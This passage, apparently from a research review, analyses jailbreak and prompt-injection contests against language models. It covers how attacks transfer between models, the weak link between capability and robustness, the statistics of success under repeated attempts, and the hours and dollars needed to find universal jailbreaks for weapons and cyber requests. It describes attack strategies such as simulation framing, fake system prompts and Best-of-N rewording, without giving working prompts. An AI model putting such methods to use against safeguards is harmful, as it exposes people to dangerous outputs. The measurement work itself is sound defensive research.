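How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared across the other models, and Zou and colleagues had also seen it in 2025.

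Anyone can download Qwen3 VL, so this result is relevant to the worry that attackers will practise privately on an open model before attacking a hosted service. Practising on a weak model seems to be poor preparation for attacking a strong one, but attacks developed on a strong model work on almost every model.

The replays also showed that these measurements are noisy. An attack sometimes failed even on the model it had originally worked on, and the researchers had the resources to run each attack only once per model.

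#### How many different attacks were there?

There were more successful attacks than distinct weaknesses, because Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks from their count but not near copies. One person submitted 63 very similar attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity.

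Near copies of an attack can also cause problems when developers train on contest results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Organisers should therefore report how many distinct methods participants found, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

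### Does greater capability make a model more robust?

The UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness came from the 2025 challenge. The institute compared models' GPQA scores with how often the contest's attacks worked on them and found an $R^2$ of 0.097. In the hijacking contest, more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was similarly weak. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.096.

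In two pairs of models, capability did not predict resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, yet attacks on it succeeded 2.58% of the time, compared with 2.41% for GPT-4o.

Thirteen models are too few to establish whether capability makes a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is compatible with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a mild harmful one.

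The comparison also mixes developers who put very different amounts of work into safeguards. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, where the training was presumably more alike, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Making a model more capable without changing anything else might well improve its resistance somewhat, but neither contest tested this.

The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. In 2025, turning on reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61% to 1.47%, but setting o3-mini to reason for longer raised its rate from 4.23% to 4.75%. In the later replays, attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

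The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building and testing them. This fits the large differences between developers, though nobody measured the effort. For someone choosing a model, a high score on a capability test is therefore not evidence that the model is hard to attack.

### Newer models and the 2026 contest

Models released in 2026 do much better on Gray Swan's tests. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5, it said the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the attack success rates after 15 attempts as 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for the later Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

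OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the commonly used robustness tests no longer find many failures in the company's latest models, so the company trained a model to invent new attacks. This seems sensible, because a static test can stop finding failures either when models improve or when its attacks go out of date. Zou warned in his talk that static tests can give "a false sense of security", although he also said that some recent models were making "incredible progress".

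An informal contest supports the same conclusion. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an email agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that held a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent it over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secrets out. But the agent was instructed not to reply, so attackers got little feedback, and the agent inferred from the volume of email that it was probably part of a security exercise. The contest also tested only one agent with one file of secrets. A professional attacker would have prepared more carefully and sent fewer emails.

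Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on 20 October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and the organisers planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. As of early December, no results comparing the models had been published. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena now has its guardrails in place, so the results may be closer to real use than those of the earlier hijacking contest.

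Fredrikson said that models had become substantially more robust since the first Arena contest, in which open models from Chinese companies were often the easiest to break. Attackers also need more technical skill now, because attacking an agent may involve planting hidden text on a website or posting images on a forum, whereas a clever message was enough to fool a chatbot. This helps explain the shrinking pool of attackers he described. He still believes that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena includes training for beginners.

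If attack success rates fall in future contests, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stopped taking part. Organisers could check by including the same older model in each contest. If attacks on it succeeded as often as before while attacks on newer models succeeded less often, the newer models would probably be more resistant.

### How far this applies to dangerous knowledge

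Some of these findings should also apply when people ask chatbots about weapons. False authority and fake system prompts work on both chatbots and agents, and a low success rate per attempt doesn't protect either from a persistent attacker. In its wider testing, which includes biological misuse, the UK institute has also seen no strong evidence that more capable models are harder to attack.

The success rates are much less useful. Prohibited content in the 2025 challenge included scams, song lyrics and malicious code, so its 4.8% success rate for direct attacks is not an estimate for questions about nerve gas. The UK institute found models much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse, where several developers have added extra safeguards, than for other malicious requests, some of which models answered without any jailbreak. The institute also suggests that topics with few legitimate uses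 are easier to protect, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

A dangerous action is often harder for a classifier to recognise than a dangerous answer. Marking an email as read, for example, is harmless unless the user needed to see it. The hijacking contest ran without filters, so it did not test the kind of classifier that stopped most attacks in Anthropic's prototype bounty. Such classifiers are probably the most important safeguard against weapons questions.

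Someone hijacking an agent may need only one harmful action to succeed, whereas a novice building a weapon needs many correct answers. An agent that reads thousands of emails a day also gives attackers many chances. A single success against each model is therefore more alarming for agents than for weapons questions.

Even the ranking of models may change with the subject of the request. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often 13 open-weight models refused harmful requests or steered the user towards something safer. Muse Glimmer ranked first on biological weapons but eighth on sexual content. A model's rank in a contest about hijacked agents is therefore weak evidence of how reliably it refuses requests for dangerous knowledge.

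## How repeated attempts raise the chance of harmful output

A low success rate per attempt did not protect any of the models in the 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, because participants kept trying. ASR@N, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, is a better measure of the effect of repeated attempts. It always rises with N, at a rate that depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

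### When every attempt has the same odds

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=1\%$, an attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. If the developer cuts $p$ to $0.1\%$, the attacker needs about ten times as many. Those extra attempts seriously hinder someone typing by hand but are only a minor obstacle for a program that can send thousands of prompts.

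### When some requests are harder than others

Putting the average success rate over all requests into this formula gives the wrong answer whenever requests have different success rates. Suppose half the requests succeed on 6.9% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is 3.45%, so the formula predicts that 97% of requests will succeed at least once within 100 attempts, but ASR@N can never exceed 50%.

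Real requests vary more smoothly than this. A common way to describe the variation is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The density of requests with success probability $p$ is

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total equal 1. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, which means that the model almost always refuses a large group of requests.

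A request with success probability $p$ is still unbroken after $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging over all requests gives the unbroken share:

$$U_N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}.$$

The integral is easy because $(1-p)^N$ merges with the power of $(1-p)$ already in the density. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions. If $\alpha=1$, the last ratio is exactly $1/(\beta+N)$, and if $\alpha=2$ it is close to $1/N^2$ for large $N$. In general it approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, so

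$$U_N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The table compares equal odds of 3.45% with a Beta(0.3, 8.4) distribution, which has the same mean.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, equal odds | ASR@N, Beta(0.3, 8.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 30% | 22% |
| 100 | 97% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 88% |

If every harmful request has the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all of them succeed within a few hundred attempts. If the chances vary across requests according to the Beta distribution, each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the share of requests that have never succeeded, because $10^{-0.3}\approx0.5$.

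The hardest requests cause this slow decline. After $N$ attempts, almost all requests with odds well above $1/N$ have broken, but few with odds well below $1/N$ have. In the example, about half the requests have odds below 1%, and 46% are unbroken after 100 attempts. About a quarter have odds below 0.1%, and 23% are unbroken after 1,000. The easy requests broke long before then, so it no longer matters whether their odds were 5% or 50%.

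These numbers are only an illustration. The mean is close to the 3.4% success rate in the 2025 challenge, but the example does not model that contest or any other. Contestants chose what to attack and improved their attacks as they went.

### The Best-of-N experiments

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced the Best-of-N attack mentioned earlier, which retries a harmful request with small random changes, in this case to its spelling and capitalisation. The experiments used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

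With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude, it succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts, whereas asking once in plain words succeeded on 0.6%. The researchers read every answer that the automated judge had flagged and counted it as a success if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete, so a success doesn't always mean that the attacker got full instructions.

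Repeating a prompt can help the attack because models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Changing the prompt adds more variation. After 500 attempts on three leading models, the altered prompts had succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as unaltered ones.

When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. At that rate, someone checking whether a reported jailbreak still works would see five replays all fail about a third of the time, even if nobody had fixed anything. It would take 14 failed replays to bring that chance below 5%.

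Repetition also makes other techniques more effective. When Hughes and colleagues combined their method with many planted examples of compliance, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The results followed a regular pattern across text, images and audio:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b},$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic. When ASR@N is close to 1, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so the pattern is much the same as the $N^{-\alpha}$ in the Beta example.

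The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the result after 10,000 (7,200 for images and audio). Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

The models are now old, and the percentages are not estimates for any current system. A later version of Hughes and colleagues' paper reports that the method also worked on o1, an early reasoning model.

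### Where the power law comes from

The power law was puzzling at first because the chance of total failure on any one request should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Best-of-N data and found that failure rates for individual requests did fall exponentially, and only the average over requests followed the power law.

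The explanation from the Beta example also applies to other distributions. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of requests near $p=0$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$. Enough very hard requests then remain at any $N$ to slow the change in the average. The shape of the distribution further from zero affects only the early part of the curve.

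This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception, with success against it rising faster than a power law. The attack could succeed on every request to that model within the budget, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, turned this exception into a second kind of curve. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the unbroken share falls as a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer, the unbroken share falls roughly as

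$$U_N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N},$$

where $\mu$ is larger when that minimum chance is higher. The exponential part eventually dominates. In their experiments, automatically optimised attack text pushed the small Llama 3.2 3B model towards this faster curve, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law. A better attack can therefore do more than raise the odds of the first attempt. It can also change how quickly further attempts pay off.

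### Predicting large N from a small test

Few testers can afford 10,000 attempts on every request, so several groups have tried to predict the result from far fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER, which has three steps:

1. Make $n$ attempts on each request and count the successes.
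2. Find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely.
3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend the curve using the fitted $\alpha$.

The last step uses

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

In the earlier example, a tester who measured 54% after 100 attempts and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.3 would correctly predict 77% after 1,000.

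The second step matters because a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still succeed with more attempts. A simpler method puts each request's observed success rate into the equal-odds formula. This treats every request with no successes as permanently safe, so the predictions are too low.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Its largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

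The average error makes the method look a little better than it is, because ten of the 12 true rates were above 87%. When nearly every request breaks the model, a prediction can't be wrong by many percentage points. The share of requests that remain unbroken is a tougher test. In one case, SABER predicted a share of 10.6%, and the true figure was 7.4%. The models tested, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were also fairly easy targets. The study did not test a model on which only a few per cent of requests ever break, where the fit would be based on a handful of successes.

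Uncertainty about $\alpha$ also matters more as the predicted number of attempts grows. Suppose the tester in the example knew only that $\alpha$ lay between 0.2 and 0.4. The prediction for 1,000 attempts would run from 71% to 82%, leaving an unbroken share of 18% to 29%. For a million attempts it would run from 93% to 99%, leaving 1% to 7%, a proportionally much wider range. The confidence interval for SABER's formula covers this uncertainty but treats the measured ASR@n as exact.

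Feng and colleagues have released software that does these calculations. It can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a target success rate. For a target of 95%, the paper's three estimates from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as $N$ grows. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text initially worked less often than attacks written by a specially trained model, but overtook them by the fifteenth attempt. An attack with a larger $\alpha$ gains more from each extra attempt, so a ranking based on single attempts may be wrong for an attacker who tries many times.

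#### Why a straight line is not enough

An older approach draws a straight line through the first part of the logarithmic graph and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points on the graph all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at larger values of $N$ than the tester reached. Some extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

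Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, but allocate attempts differently. They make each new attempt on the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Most attempts therefore go to the hard requests, which determine the result at large $N$. This allocation did well in simulations, especially when a few requests were much harder than the rest. On real data, however, they could not separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

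### The trap model

A newer proposal, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), rejects the fixed power law. It compares the model to a particle that sits in a valley and occasionally jumps out. The valley is the model's tendency to give safe answers, and each attempt is a jump at the barrier around it. One part of the barrier depends only on the request. The other part changes with each rewording and is easier to cross when the model chooses its words more randomly. Five numbers describe a model's resistance to a given attack: the average and spread of each part, and the correlation between them.

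Predictions of ASR@N depend most on how the total barrier varies between requests. If the barrier's height is $E$, an attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-E}$. Biroli assumes that $E$ roughly follows a bell curve, which makes the success probability log-normal instead of Beta. A log-normal distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. The unbroken share still falls slowly at first, but the exponent keeps growing, so the curve bends downwards instead of following a straight line. In one experiment, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred.

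If that is right, a Beta curve fitted to early results tends to make a model look safer at large $N$ than it is. Biroli tested this on two small Qwen models by fitting both curves to 100 rewordings of each request and predicting the result after 10,000. The trap model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta curve's estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and nearly 2 on the other.

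This is decent evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the method saves testers any work. The fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 rewordings, or 30,000 answers per request, which is more than the 10,000 it was meant to predict. All the models in the study were open and had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the attacks added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do to a hosted service. However, a smaller test with altered text gave similar results.

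Biroli also offers another explanation for the exponential curve that Halder and colleagues describe. Because a test set contains a limited number of requests, once all but the hardest have succeeded, the average depends on that one request and falls exponentially, whatever shape the curve would have with more requests. With 400 requests and a lenient judge, this happened between 100 and 1,000 attempts on the smaller Qwen model. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart without much larger test sets.

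For short-range predictions, the choice of curve may not matter much. On that model, the Beta curve and the trap model were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Nobody has compared them on a heavily guarded commercial system.

### Results for newer models

Most published results for repeated attempts on recent models concern prompt injection, where Anthropic has released the most detail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The figures for ten attempts are close, but the gap at 100 is what one would expect if some scenarios were much harder than others.

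VentureBeat reports that attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by type of agent. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts, so buyers can't rely on results from one use to judge the model in another.

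The Decoder reported a Gray Swan figure of 2.0% after 15 attempts for the later Opus 5, but this single result doesn't show how the rate would change with more attempts. If every scenario had the same odds, 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt, and 74% after 1,000. If the attacks could work on only 2% of scenarios, the rate would stay at 2% however many attempts were made. Readers need results at several values of $N$ to tell these cases apart.

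Developers often don't publish results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in spring 2026. Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8 showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google's and Meta's documents gave no results for repeated attempts.

There is less evidence on requests for harmful information. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful requests. An even spread would give each request at most about 40 attempts per model. Best-of-N used only 159 requests, but made up to 10,000 attempts on each. That makes it better for measuring the effect of repeated attempts, while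 testing more requests is better for finding subjects where safeguards are weak.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Attackers learn

All these curves are based on the assumption that a request's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. That is reasonable when prompts are reworded at random, but not when people drop what fails and build on what partly works. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method for this reason. Because people learn from earlier attempts, their success should rise faster than a curve fitted to those attempts would predict.

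Because attackers learn as they go, success on one request can also lead to success on others. When an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, most of the remaining requests in that domain succeed almost at once. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier attempts does not predict this jump.

But a large number of attempts can overstate how many different ideas an attacker has tried. If an idea fails against a model, near copies of it, like those in Gray Swan's hijacking contest, add very little.

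#### Some requests may be unbreakable

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so SABER always predicts that ASR@N will reach 100% eventually. A real system might never answer certain requests under a given attack, for example because a classifier recognises every version the attack can produce. If a share $u$ of requests is unbreakable and the rest leave an unbroken share $U_N$, then

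$$\text{ASR@}N=(1-u)(1-U_N),$$

which levels off at $1-u$. If 10% of requests were unbreakable and the others followed the earlier Beta example, ASR@10,000 would be 79% instead of 88%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a curve that levels off in this way, with the attacker's computing resources in place of the number of attempts.

It is very hard to show that a request is unbreakable. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 failures, that upper limit is 0.03%. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Biroli reports that up to 43 of 400 requests never broke under stricter judging. These requests may be impossible to break or just very hard.

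#### Judges make mistakes

A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, as in the earlier example of a perfectly safe model that appeared to fail. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, 100 times each. ASR was 0% with one attempt per request. With 100, it was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model assessed the answers. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%, so repetition clearly did produce harmful answers, but on fewer than half as many requests as the refusal-phrase judge counted.

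The judge matters even more in Biroli's experiments. In a check of 500 answers from one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful flags and 79% of a second, stricter judge's. The trap model still predicted better than the Beta curve with the stricter judge, so the conclusion about the curve's shape holds, but the success rates measured with the main judge are far too high.

False alarms can also hide real successes. Best-of-N stopped working on a request as soon as the judge reported a success. If a person later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken, even though the attack had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the success rate seemed to level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Checking each reported success before stopping would avoid the problem.

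#### The target changes

The curves are also based on safeguards that stay the same, but the developer of a hosted service may retrain a classifier or ban the attacker's account long before the attacker makes 10,000 attempts.

### How to report ASR@N

A useful report gives ASR@N at several values, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and states whether each new attempt repeated the same prompt, reworded it at random or revised it after seeing the answer. Attacks should be compared at the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites prompts had a 64% success rate on Vicuna-7B, compared with 32% for a story-based attack. They then allowed each attack at most five answers per request, which also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. Under that limit, the rewriting attack had a 16% success rate and the story-based attack had 66%.

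They also recommend sending the plain request, without the jailbreak, as many times as the jailbreak is attempted. Otherwise, testers may credit the jailbreak with successes that came from repetition alone.

If the testers made at least $N$ attempts on each request, they don't need a model to estimate ASR@N. For a request with $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that a random selection of $N$ attempts includes at least one success is

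$$1-\binom{n-s}{N}\bigg/\binom{n}{N}.$$

For example, this gives 19% for $N=10$ when 2 of 100 attempts succeed. The tester then averages over all requests. The method suits random attempts, whose order doesn't matter. Human attackers improve with practice, so for them it is better to report how many attempts the model resisted on each request before its first failure, counting attempts in the order they happened.

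The margin of error should reflect the number of requests, not just the number of attempts. Suppose 27 of 50 requests produce harmful output within 100 attempts each. ASR@100 is 54%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 67%. Treating the 5,000 attempts as independent results would give a margin of only about 1.4 points either way, which is far too narrow if the 50 requests are meant to represent a wider class.

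To find the interval for a full curve, the tester can draw a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then recalculate ASR@N, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If several requests are versions of the same question, the tester should draw them as a group. Best-of-N's error bars came from reshuffling the attempts on a fixed set of 159 requests, so they show random variation between attempts but not how the results might differ on other requests.

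Predictions beyond the tested $N$ belong in a separate column from measurements, with the curve that produced them. Fitting both a Beta and a log-normal distribution and reporting the range of predictions would be sensible. The main tests of the older methods extrapolated about tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues note that leading developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that, and they could not measure success rates below one in 10,000 with their own data. Some AI services handle billions of interactions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in these experiments could still happen regularly in use.

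## Measuring robustness in hours and dollars

A patient attacker eventually breaks most models, so testers increasingly ask how much effort a jailbreak takes. Security engineers have long estimated this effort for other systems. They call it the work factor, and they assume the attacker knows the system's design. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by comparing attacks that use the same amount of computation. Many attackers will give up if a jailbreak takes more effort than they expect it to be worth, so a high work factor can deter them even though a jailbreak is still possible.

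An attacker's effort can be measured in expert hours, the number of queries or the cost of those queries, and an attack that takes more of one doesn't always take more of the others. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise against combining everything into one score. They recommend reporting the resources used separately from how harmful the answers were, and plotting successes against the attacker's budget.

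### Counting the failures

The simplest measure, in *TRACE* (2026), divides the average effort spent on each harmful request by the attack success rate:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{average effort}}{\text{ASR}}.$$

This calculation includes the effort that went into failures, and it also works for human testers. Suppose five testers attack a model. Two succeed, after 5 and 9 hours, and three give up after 20 hours each. The successful testers took 7 hours on average, but the group spent 74 hours on two jailbreaks, or 37 hours per jailbreak. Dividing the average time per tester by the success rate gives the same result, $14.8/0.4=37$. Someone who doesn't know in advance whether they will succeed should expect to need closer to 37 hours per jailbreak. Anthropic's figure of 27 hours per universal jailbreak in its later bounties averages only the successful testers, so it is comparable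 to the 7 hours here.

*TRACE* also divides this cost by the cost of breaking the same model without its defence. A ratio of 10 means the defence made a jailbreak ten times as expensive. Ratios are easier to compare across studies than raw hours because a skilled attacker is faster against both versions.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis to show whether jailbreaks came early or late, which an average can't do. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The paper plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded after each new strategy. Requests that never succeed stay in the calculation, and the area under the curve is larger when jailbreaks come early.

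### Expert hours

The best-known measurement of effort comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. They needed only 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known attack worked on it. For the later one, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort.

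This is good evidence that some safeguards have improved, but the factor of 40 is very uncertain. It is based on one test of each system, and the institute didn't name the systems, so they may come from different developers. The team also broke the earlier system in 10 minutes only because somebody had already published a suitable attack. Now that the team has the new attack, it might need only minutes to break the later system again. But the team probably became more skilled between the tests, which would make the true improvement larger. The institute also notes that compliance is not the same as risk, since an answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow.

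Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red team, which he leads, called time "a pretty rough metric" and gave some more comparisons:

- One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
- Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.
- Downloadable models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

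The gap between subject areas within a single model was nearly as large as the gap between the two systems in the headline comparison. A claim that a model takes hours to jailbreak is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of request. Davies thinks this explains why a model can look very robust in its developer's documents while people on social media break it within a day, since the developer and those people are often testing different requests.

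In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The biology jailbreak that took seven hours involved a different subject and a different system, so the shorter time here doesn't show that robustness fell.

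Hours also measure effort less well when software automates much of the testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system, which eventually gave dangerous instructions. A few hours of expert time can now include far more attempts than a person could type, so testers should also report the number of queries and the computing cost.

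### FAR.AI's test in July 2026

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known techniques against four leading models. They applied their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak separately to each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and half openly malicious requests.

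Trying every combination on every request would have been very expensive, so the researchers used three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it if at least four worked. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half went on to the full 72. This screening saves a lot of money and loses few universal jailbreaks, because a combination that works on 10% of requests has only about a 0.5% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works on 75% has a 97% chance.

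| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively. Across the models and domains that broke, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems to be a good guide to where a model is weak, but it greatly understates what a skilled person can do there.

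The two models with no universal jailbreaks seem to be protected somewhat differently. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's systems blocked all of them before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's systems blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but few of the others, so in chemistry, for example, most refusals came from Sol itself.

The costs of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They include payments for using the models, but not the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit or replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures show relative difficulty rather than an absolute price. Still, FAR.AI says that some of the successful jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

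FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, misleadingly describes the $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. A jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

### From success rates to a price

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and then stop, which dividing spending by successes doesn't measure. The attacker tries combinations in random order, testing each on 8 requests. Only combinations that succeed on at least half get a longer test, 103 requests in total for each, to confirm that they are universal. That number of requests gives an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

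The estimated cost is

$$\bar c\times\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a query and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen. There are $|V|$ combinations, and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests. The last fraction corrects for near copies.

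Suppose a query costs 5 cents and a fifth of combinations pass the screen. Each combination then takes 27 queries on average, or $1.35. If the values of $w_v$ add up to 50 across 1,000 combinations, the attacker tries about 20 before finding one that passes, which costs $27. A correction factor of 2 for near copies would raise the estimate to $54.

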